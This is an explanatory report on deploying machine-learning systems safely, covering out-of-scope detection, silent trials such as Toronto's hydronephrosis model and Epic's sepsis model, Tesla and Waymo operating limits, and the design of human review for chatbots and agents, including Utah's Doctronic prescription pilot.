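They tested the router on 6,492 logged messages from real users, not on live traffic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.852 when it sent relatively few messages to the larger model, 0.857 when it sent a moderate number and 0.853 when it sent many. Sending every message gave 0.850, so the extra computing did not improve the score. With a model without the special training, the score fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as the router sent more messages.

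When the trained model was applied to every message, it caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, but only 50.8% of the messages it flagged were out of scope. If a company passed all the flagged messages to its employees, about half would fit an existing intent.

The threshold also limits how many out-of-scope messages the second step can catch, because the larger model only receives the messages the router forwards. On a public dataset from a seller of fitness supplements, the router forwarded between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope messages, depending on the threshold. At the least sensitive setting, the larger model therefore could not catch the remaining 30%.

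*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports another comparison, using CLINC150, a public collection of requests with 150 intents and a separate out-of-scope group. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the collection, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope". The two models were almost equally accurate overall.

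| CLINC150 | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests sorted correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Typical response time | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | No charge per request | $0.25 |

Claude Haiku caught far more out-of-scope requests but also raised more false alarms. Judging by the published scores, it wrongly labeled about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope requests as out of scope, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. The test also contained 1,000 out-of-scope requests, 18% of the total. In a product where such requests are rarer, Claude Haiku would have fewer to catch, so its false alarms would matter more by comparison. Rodrigues and Vas suggest combining a fast classifier with a language model when out-of-scope requests matter, much as the router does.

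In October 2026, Rafe and Das showed that a confidence threshold set only to limit in-scope errors can let through many out-of-scope requests. They gave Jev 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. Jev's confidence ranked them well, with the in-scope request scoring higher in about 92% of pairs containing one from each group. But at the threshold that kept in-scope errors near 5%, Jev still accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests.

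Jev was already right on 91% of in-scope requests, so it needed to abstain on only about 8% of them to reach the target. The resulting threshold was too low to exclude many out-of-scope requests. Another decision model, Kev-9B, accepted 1.5% of out-of-scope requests but also rejected 39% of in-scope requests.

Adding an explicit "out of scope" option helped. Jev then accepted 19.5% of out-of-scope requests and still routed 92.5% of the in-scope ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model, the share accepted fell from 16.5% to 3.5% when the researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Some smaller models rarely chose the new option, so a deployer can't assume that adding it will solve the problem. The deployer should include out-of-scope requests in the held-out data and measure both how often the model accepts them and how often it fails to route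 in-scope requests.

### What input checks cannot detect

An input check cannot detect a concept shift, such as the one that occurs when the hypothetical manufacturer extends its warranty. Customers' questions are as close to the training data as before, and the unchanged model gives its outdated answers with the same confidence scores, so the check does not flag more requests.

Lowering the threshold would not help, but a fixed limit on something other than the question might. For example, the maker could record which version of the warranty terms it tested the assistant with, and have its software stop the assistant from answering warranty questions whenever the current version differs. This only works for changes that someone records. If a supplier quietly changes a part so that it no longer fits, the maker will find out from customers or employees who check the answers.

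There are also mathematical limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an algorithm that has to produce a detector from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

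They prove that learnability requires the following condition:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

Here α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The condition requires a single detector that does as well on each group as the best detector for that group alone. It can fail if the groups overlap. Suppose owners of a tested oven and of an untested one both write "How do I reset the timer?" A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on the familiar group, and one that flags everything makes none on the unfamiliar group, so the right side of the equation is zero. But no single detector can both accept and flag the same text, so it makes errors on at least one group and the left side is above zero.

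Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples alone don't show whether an input in a gap is unfamiliar or just a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet. A 2024 extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by Fang, Li and Liu, reaches similar results for the measures researchers commonly use to score detectors.

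These proofs rule out a method that works everywhere, but not one that works in a particular setting. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a looser definition of learnability, which doesn't require a limit on the number of examples to be fixed in advance. Under this definition, detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from all possible familiar ones, but it isn't enough for the two groups merely to be separate. When that distance is known, the detector can safely accept any input within it of a familiar example it was trained on. It will wrongly flag many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as its examples cover more of the familiar range.

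This helps explain why detectors can do well on tests with obviously strange images and badly on subtler cases. The appliance maker can't count on unfamiliar questions looking very different from familiar ones. Questions about models "WX-400" and "WX-440" can differ by a single digit, yet the maker may have tested the assistant on only one of those models. Looking up the model number in a list of tested models would be far more reliable than measuring how similar the two questions are.

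### Handing the case over in time

When a check flags a case, the system needs a fallback. A chatbot can pass the question to an employee, and a driverless car can stop. The fallback has to work under the same conditions that caused the model to abstain. If the appliance maker's employees work only from nine to five, the chatbot needs to tell a customer who writes at midnight when to expect an answer, or suggest a page of the manual to consult in the meantime.

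The more time a person needs to respond, the earlier the system must hand over. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The aircraft may be moving at 15.43 metres per second, so it covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the software to recognise it and raise the alert. If the software takes longer, the pilot can't stop in time even by reacting within 3 seconds.

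A support assistant can usually wait hours for an employee to respond. In an emergency, such as the dryer that smells of burning, the assistant immediately gives a fixed instruction to switch the machine off, and the employee can deal with the rest later.

### An image-quality check in Thai clinics

The harm from abstaining depends on what happens to the person whose case the system declines to assess. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Nurses took the photographs and could get a result within minutes, whereas a specialist's reading could take weeks.

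The system rejected photographs that were too blurred or dark, to reduce the risk of wrong results. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photographs were often poor. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see enough in a rejected image to judge it themselves.

Under the original procedure, a patient without a usable image had to see an eye specialist elsewhere, even if nothing suggested disease. That could mean a long journey and a day off work. Retaking the photographs took nurses' time and frustrated patients. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records to decide whether a visit was necessary.

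We can't tell from the 21% figure whether the quality limit was too strict, because nobody reported how often the model would have read the rejected images correctly. But the fallback was clearly too burdensome for a check that triggered so often. The team could have anticipated much of this by taking photographs in the clinic rooms and counting the rejections before choosing the fallback.

### Geofenced robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot

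A geofence is a fixed limit on location, and Waymo uses one to keep its robotaxis in areas it has approved. According to Waymo's safety report, a passenger can't choose a destination outside the area, and the software will not plan a route that leaves it. If conditions such as the weather become unsuitable, the car is supposed to find a safe place to stop. Because there is no driver to take over, Waymo has to enforce the operational design domain itself. The geofence keeps the car off roads the company hasn't prepared it for, but it can't detect whether the car will handle a particular situation inside the area correctly.

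Tesla took a different approach with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Tesla stated in its manuals that the steering feature was for limited-access highways, which have entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic, but drivers could engage it on many other roads. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. After investigating, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

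A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Again, Autopilot was active on a highway with cross traffic, and the car drove into the side of a truck. In its 2020 report, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention. It also listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

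Tesla replied to the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This argument has some merit, since the driver can see roadworks or fog that a map doesn't show and remains legally responsible for the car. But it relies on the driver knowing the limits and staying attentive, which a location check would not require. In a December 2023 recall of more than two million US cars, Tesla added warnings and further checks on drivers who used the steering feature outside limited-access highways, but it still did not confine the feature to those highways.

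A jury considered the question in a case about a crash near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, and his car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such a road. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

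On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case also concerned Tesla's warnings and how well the car monitored its driver, so the verdict doesn't show that the missing location limit alone would have made Tesla liable. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

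## Running the system silently before it affects anyone

Most tests of scope rules and thresholds use questions or images collected earlier. A silent run, in which the system processes live inputs but its outputs affect nobody, can reveal differences between the test set and real use, and faults in the live connection.

### How a silent run works

The deployer connects the system to the inputs it will receive after launch. Software logs each output with its input, the time and the system's version, and hides the output from everyone who makes decisions about the case. Once the right answer is known, the evaluation team adds it to the log. The team then calculates the same measures as in development, overall and for each subgroup, such as patients of each sex or owners of discontinued machines.

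Hiding the outputs also prevents them from changing the outcomes used to evaluate the model. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and a doctor sees the warning and treats the patient in time to prevent it. The log then shows a warning with no deterioration after it, which looks like a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that this effect can make a useful system appear to be getting worse.

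Running the system on a live connection also tests the data supply. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking whether the necessary inputs arrive reliably, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

On the first day, before any right answers arrived, the hypothetical appliance maker would have seen that far more questions than expected were about discontinued machines.

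### The hydronephrosis trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some children have an obstruction that requires surgery. Doctors usually monitor children with the condition using repeated ultrasounds for several years, and sometimes painful invasive tests. The model was meant to use ultrasound images to predict which children would need surgery.

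The team's main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The development data contained 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients. On a randomly chosen fifth of these, the model had an AUC of 0.90.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on images from current clinic visits, while the clinicians treated the children without seeing its predictions. This first silent run covered 523 observations from 150 patients. The AUC was 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

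The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, up from 36%). The new images were PNGs, some of them unprocessed, whereas the development images were processed JPEGs.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUC | Obstructed kidneys found | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
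| Original | Development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, format corrected | First silent run | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Images only, format corrected | First silent run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent run | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

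The file format accounted for nearly all of the failure. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Putting the new images through the original processing steps solved the problem only when the team also saved them as JPEGs before loading them into the model. The test on development data could not have exposed this fault, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

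The team used the first silent run to find the correction, so the AUC of 0.85 on the images from that run is weak evidence that the correction works in general. For better evidence, they retrained the model on both sets of data and did a second silent run, with 711 observations from 202 patients.

In that run, the model with age and side found at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup that had any. Kwong and colleagues take this as support for the model's safety, but some subgroups were tiny. The second run included only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls and one in children with swelling on both sides. Finding all six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%.

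### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and it still issued alerts in 18% of all stays.

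Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the AUCs of other Epic models were also lower and more variable in outside tests than in Epic's own reports.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a warning at that point adds little.

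Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version learns from cases that meet Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version sent alerts to staff while the first ran silently. Across the health systems, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

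This comparison may slightly favour the second version. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert could have prompted those orders and so helped make its own prediction count as correct. But the overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which suggests this did not happen often.

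Each site needed its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases before they met the definition of sepsis, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. At those thresholds, only 13% of the flagged visits at Michigan and 25% at Emory involved sepsis. A hospital can use a silent run to find its own threshold and count the alerts it would produce before any nurse has to respond to one.

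### What to decide before the run

A team should choose its measure before it sees any results. At Michigan, the second Epic model's AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once, and 13% of its alarms were correct. When they judged each score, calculated every 15 minutes, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75 and 2% of alarms were correct. Both calculations are legitimate, so a team that chose between them afterwards could pick the more flattering one.

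The team also needs enough cases of whatever the system is supposed to detect. If a model finds 18 of 20 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. In the four health systems, between 2.2% and 7.1% of visits involved sepsis, so a hospital would need roughly 9,100 visits to collect 200 cases at the lowest rate and 2,800 at the highest.

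*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 131 studies of approved AI products that analyse eye images. Only 29 of the studies calculated the sample size they needed, and five of those did not reach it.

The length of the run depends mostly on how many cases the team needs. The invented appliance maker described earlier needed 299 requests for a refund or warranty decision to test whether the assistant reliably refuses them. If it gets ten such requests among its 2,000 a day, collecting 299 takes 30 days. The run may also have to cover a full week or season. The team then has to wait for the right answers, which in Toronto meant finding out which children had surgery.

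*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a locked model, meaning one that nobody changes during the run. Otherwise the results would come from a mixture of versions. It also recommends counting how often patients fall outside the group the model supports. For the appliance maker, this would mean counting out-of-scope requests.

Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the project if the results are poor. It helps if this person is responsible for the work the model will affect and did not build the model.

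### Duke's stage gates

*Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes how Duke University's health system has turned these decisions into a fixed sequence of stages. A model must pass each stage before moving to the next.

1. Before anyone builds the model, clinical experts help define the outcome, and the team sets targets relative to current practice.
2. The team trains and tests the model on past patients. Where possible, it also tests on more recent patients and on patients from Duke's community hospitals.
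3. The model runs silently on live data in the hospital's record system. At the end, the team compares its outputs with what happened to each patient.
4. The model enters routine care, with a short information sheet that tells clinicians how to use it and when not to.

At the second stage, the team counts the alerts per shift, measures how long each one takes to evaluate, and estimates the consequences of each kind of error. A model with a good AUC can therefore still fail because it would create too much work. During the silent run, selected clinical leaders see the results after a delay and check whether the thresholds make sense. The team gets a clinical opinion on individual cases without the live predictions affecting patients' care.

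Live data also need attention. While building a model to identify patients at risk of kidney failure, the Duke team found 14 names in the records for entries related to creatinine, a substance used to check how well the kidneys work. A model connected to only one of those names could have missed many results.

### How common silent runs are

Published silent trials are still rare in medicine. Of the 36 approved eye-imaging products that Ong and colleagues identified, only two had a silent trial as their strongest published evidence. Five others had stronger evidence, either from studies in which the product affected care or from routine use. The count is uncertain because many papers described their methods too vaguely to show whether clinicians had seen the outputs.

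In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues found 18 studies of how medical AI performed or was managed after development. Few of these were silent runs, and their methods varied. Performance does not always collapse as it did in Toronto. In a 2023 study by Schinkel and colleagues, the performance of a model for deciding on blood cultures remained stable while the clinical context changed. The team could see this change because it tracked admissions, the mix of patients and the share of positive cultures as well as the model's accuracy.

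Even the simpler step of testing on later patients is unusual. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, could confirm it in only 7 of 150 publications on AI in joint replacement. The timing was unclear in another 86.

### Language models and agents

A language model can draft replies to real messages without anyone sending the drafts. The drafts are hard to judge because two different replies to the same message can both be right. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest comparing them with a reference answer or scoring them against a fixed list of criteria, including factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements. A second language model can help score them.

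An employee's reply is a useful reference, but it is sometimes wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and the human disagreed, the human was wrong. The appliance maker should therefore have a third person settle disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the assistant.

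The maker can grade a sample of the drafts. In a week it receives 14,000 questions, 4,200 of them about discontinued machines. Suppose technicians grade 300 random drafts about current machines and find 285 correct (95%), then grade 300 about discontinued machines and find 180 correct (60%). At three minutes per draft, this takes 30 hours. The plain average of the two rates is 77.5%, but weighting them by each group's share of the week's questions gives an estimated overall accuracy of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

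The maker could also replay logged questions through the assistant. This is quick, and it allows a fair comparison of two system prompts on the same questions. But the software has to reconstruct the information that was available at the time, such as which parts were in stock. In longer conversations, the customer's recorded reply may not fit what the assistant said, for example if the assistant asks for the model number where the employee asked for the purchase date. Replay therefore works best one message at a time, with the real conversation up to that point as context.

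Hiding an agent's text is not enough, because the agent could still change an order. The deployer can let it read live data but intercept every command that would change something, and should enforce this block through the agent's permissions rather than its prompt. If the agent tries to cancel an order, the software logs the command without carrying it out, and a reviewer later compares it with what an employee did.

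A silent run becomes less realistic with each step the agent takes. To continue after the intercepted cancellation, the agent needs a response from the software. If that response is always success, the test won't show how the agent handles a rejected command. A copy of the order system that accepts changes without affecting real customers would give more realistic responses, but the maker would have to build it and keep it up to date.

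### What a silent run cannot show

Because nobody sees the system's output during a silent run, the run cannot show whether reviewers will accept wrong suggestions or ignore right ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run cannot directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

Duke learned this from a tool for emergency departments. The leaders of its intensive care unit wanted to identify low-risk patients with a certain type of heart attack, so that fewer of them would occupy intensive care beds. Emergency doctors overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They had to enter data by hand to benefit another department, and they saw no need for software to advise them on their own work. These problems would not have appeared in the log of a silent run, however accurate the tool was.

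Customers may also behave differently once they know they are writing to a machine. During the appliance maker's silent run, nobody would try to talk the assistant into selling a washing machine for $1, because nobody would know it existed. The maker has to test separately how the assistant handles such attempts.

A silent run also gives no information about actions that nobody took. If the Toronto model had recommended surgery for a child the surgeons did not operate on, the team could not have observed whether an operation would have helped. The same problem affects the answers used to judge the model, since the study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, a decision that depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

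*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate the results of a different way of deciding. Roughly, analysts look for past cases in which doctors did what the model would have recommended, and adjust for differences between those patients and the rest. This cannot work for a type of patient if no doctor ever took the recommended action for them. It can also mislead if doctors based their choices on information missing from the records.

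Withholding the outputs can raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because a patient may go without a warning that doctors could have acted on. Withholding warnings is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they are reliable, as in Toronto, where acting on them would have meant treating every kidney as obstructed. It becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the model is right, so the team should agree before the run on what results would end it early.

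## Setting up human review for the launch

Once a silent run has given good enough results, the outputs can start to reach people. The deployer then has to decide which outputs a person reviews, whether the review happens before or after they take effect, who reviews them, what the reviewers see and what the reviewers can stop.

Utah agreed to a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would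 review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. In every phase, the chatbot may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment. The state replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it refused to suspend the pilot because a physician still reviewed every decision. That reason for refusing is strongest in phase one, since most patients in phase three will receive a renewal that no physician has read.

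### How many errors get through

If a system produces N outputs, a share p of them is wrong, and reviewers read them all and catch a share d of the errors, then

errors released = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose fixes made after the silent run have cut the invented appliance assistant's error rate to 3%. It drafts 2,000 replies a day, so 60 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors stop 42 and release 18. Reviewing every reply at 90 seconds each takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for about seven people.

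The maker could instead review only the 400 replies with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose these contain 60% of the errors. If s is the share of all errors that are in the reviewed group, the formula becomes N × p × (1 − s × d). Here that gives 60 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 35.

| Replies reviewed per day (invented) | Hours | Errors caught | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 |
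| 400 least certain | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 400 least certain and 100 random others | 12.5 | 26 | 34 |
| All 2,000 | 50 | 42 | 18 |

In the 10 hours they spend on the least certain replies, reviewers stop an error about every 24 minutes. Reading the other 1,600 replies takes them 40 hours, and they stop an error about every two hours and 20 minutes. These figures assume that the catch rate stays at 70% however much the reviewers read. The maker would have to measure whether it does.

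### Confident errors and serious errors

Reviewers who check only the 400 least certain replies miss the 24 errors among the other 1,600. The random sample of 100 gives the maker its only systematic view of the replies that the assistant gives with confidence, though it stops only about one more error a day.

Suppose the maker extends its warranty but forgets to update the assistant, which then wrongly tells 40 customers a day, with high confidence, that their machines are out of warranty. None of these replies is among the 400 least certain. A daily random sample of 100 from the other 1,600 would include at least one of these errors on 92% of days, and a reviewer who knows the new terms could spot it. Reviewers can also use the sample to check the silent run's estimate that the least certain replies contain 60% of the errors.

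The table counts all errors equally, although a wrong answer about a sparking plug could start a fire and one about cleaning a filter usually wastes a few minutes. The maker should therefore have a person check replies on certain topics, regardless of the confidence score. If 50 replies a day concern electric shocks, leaks or overheating, checking them all takes an hour and a quarter.

Reviewing every output makes sense when there are few of them or when almost any error could do serious harm, as with prescriptions. It can also make sense for the first days of a large service, while nobody knows where the errors are. After that, the maker would get more from its reviewers by having them check replies on dangerous topics, the least certain replies and a random sample.

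### Before or after the output takes effect

A person should check an output before it is used if its effects could be serious and hard to undo, provided the recipient can wait. The recipient of a written message often can. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists draft replies to patients among the functions that Epic Systems offers hospitals. Poursoltan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a clinician accepts, edits or rejects each such draft before it is used.

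Checking afterwards can work if the reviewer finds the error in time to correct it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that sometimes misses a fraudulent payment but finds it soon enough to reverse it. The appliance maker could check advice on spare parts this way. If the assistant names the wrong part in the morning and an employee writes to the customer that afternoon, the customer has probably lost nothing, or at worst has to cancel an order. Advice on stopping a leak is different because the customer will act on it within minutes.

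If people review the outputs after they go out, the formula gives the number of errors that stay uncorrected. If employees read all 2,000 replies in the afternoon and catch 70% of the errors, 18 stay uncorrected, but all 60 have already reached customers. Doctronic's prescription renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so a physician who checks a day later can still prevent most of a wrong course, though the patient may already have taken the first tablets.

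A reviewer can also watch conversations live. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 conversations between patients and AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, and never had to stop one. With a sample that small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test how the chatbot handles an emergency. Live review occupies a physician for the full length of every conversation, which is practical in a small trial but not for a service meant to save physicians' time.

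### Who reviews, and what they see

Reviewers must know enough to recognise the errors. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can catch what a fallible reviewer overlooked, but can't make up for missing knowledge. In the appliance maker's case, a second reader who also caught 70% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the 18 released errors to about 5 and take another 50 hours. But if half of the 18 concern wiring that no support employee understands, the second reader would miss those nine too, and about 12 errors would get through. Sending wiring questions to a technician would be cheaper and more effective.

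Some outputs have no suitable reviewer. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can usefully supervise a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often can't foresee what a change will do. Automated tests, which run the changed program and compare its results with the expected ones, are a better check for such changes.

Reviewers also need the evidence behind an output. An employee who sees only the sentence "You need part 4471" can't tell whether it is right. The screen should show the customer's message, the model number and the relevant page of the manual beside the draft. If finding that page takes four minutes, employees who have 90 seconds for each reply will have to guess. Ngo and colleagues recommend denying approval by default for consequential decisions. On the maker's system, a draft would stay unsent if an employee closed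 the window without deciding.

### The power to stop the system

A reviewer who can only correct one reply at a time will keep correcting the same mistake. An employee who sees a third wrong warranty answer in an hour should be able to switch off warranty answers and send those questions to colleagues without first asking a manager. If the employee was mistaken, some customers wait longer than necessary. The maker can require a supervisor's agreement to switch the answers back on, because restarting too early could do more harm than waiting.

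In the AMIE study, the researchers decided in advance what would justify stopping a conversation: concern about immediate harm, emotional distress or potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. They deliberately kept these grounds broad. A narrow list would have been easier to apply consistently, but the physician might have hesitated over a danger that was not on it.

In Utah, a physician can reject a single renewal during phase one, and the state can end the whole pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the Office or the company withdraw at any time and for any reason. The Office gets much of its information from the company's monthly reports, which must give the agreement rate between the chatbot and physicians separately for renewals the chatbot accepted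 and those it refused. A combined rate could hide a dangerous fault. If physicians agreed with 98% of 900 refusals but only 70% of 100 acceptances, the combined rate would be 95.2%, even though the chatbot would have approved 30 renewals that a physician thought wrong.

### Agents that ask before they act

An agent may take dozens of small steps in one job, and a person who has to approve each of them saves little time. The deployer therefore needs to decide which steps require approval. Ngo and colleagues sketch designs for doing this in pathology, the examination of tissue to diagnose disease, but these designs are not in use.

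One agent helps a pathologist choose chemical stains for an unidentified tumour. It reads the draft report and the patient's history, looks up suitable stains, and removes any that the laboratory can't provide. It then proposes a list, with a reason and a source for each stain. The pathologist can approve, change or reject the list, and the agent places the order only after approval.

Another agent distributes cases among pathologists. It assigns routine cases itself, but asks a supervisor before making an assignment that would exceed a pathologist's maximum daily load, fall outside their approved specialty, or move a case that a pathologist has already opened. A third agent proofreads reports and may only suggest edits.

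The ordering software should hold every order until a pathologist has approved it. Ngo and colleagues recommend moving from a silent run to a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a fallback that staff have tested. They call an approval click "theater" if the reviewer can't understand or challenge the proposal.

If the appliance maker later let its assistant book repair visits, it could allow bookings without approval, since staff can cancel a visit. An employee should first approve any order for a part that the supplier won't take back.

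### What reviewers record

For each reply, the software can store the customer's message, the draft, the assistant's version, the text that the customer received and the time the review took. The reviewer adds a decision (accepted, edited or rejected) and a reason from a short list, such as "wrong fact", "missing information" or "outside the task". The reason matters because an edit may correct a dangerous error or just make the tone friendlier. When reviewers make no edits, the drafts may be accurate or the reviewers may not be reading them closely, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out.

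Airbnb collected more detailed records in a pilot with 40 support employees and more than 5,000 customer cases, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An employee saw two suggested replies in random order and recorded which was better, whether they used it and why. The employee also rated the documents behind the replies and named any missing information. A human expert and a language model then compared these notes with what the employee had sent to the customer and flagged contradictions.

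Airbnb used the notes to retrain its models and shortened the retraining cycle from three months to weeks. The share of correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2%. Retraining on notes people wrote outside live support raised it to 86.8%, so just over half of the improvement did not depend on collecting notes during live support.

The timing of the notes made a meaningful difference only for missing information. In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, the checkers agreed with 76.5% of the entries on missing information that employees made during the case, and with 63.9% of those made afterwards. A busy support team could therefore have employees record missing information during the case and leave the other items until the customer has an answer.

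The pilot also showed the value of recording which replies employees used, as well as which they preferred. When Airbnb trained a model on the replies that employees clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the training data included only preferred replies that employees had also used, citation accuracy was 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718.

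The maker can turn each corrected reply into a new test question with a known answer, provided it doesn't also train on that reply. It also has to account for how it chose the replies. In the invented example, the 400 least certain replies contain 36 errors, a rate of 9%, while the rest have a rate of 1.5%. A test set made only from the 400 would give an error rate three times the assistant's actual rate, so the maker has to weight the two groups by size, as it did in the silent run.

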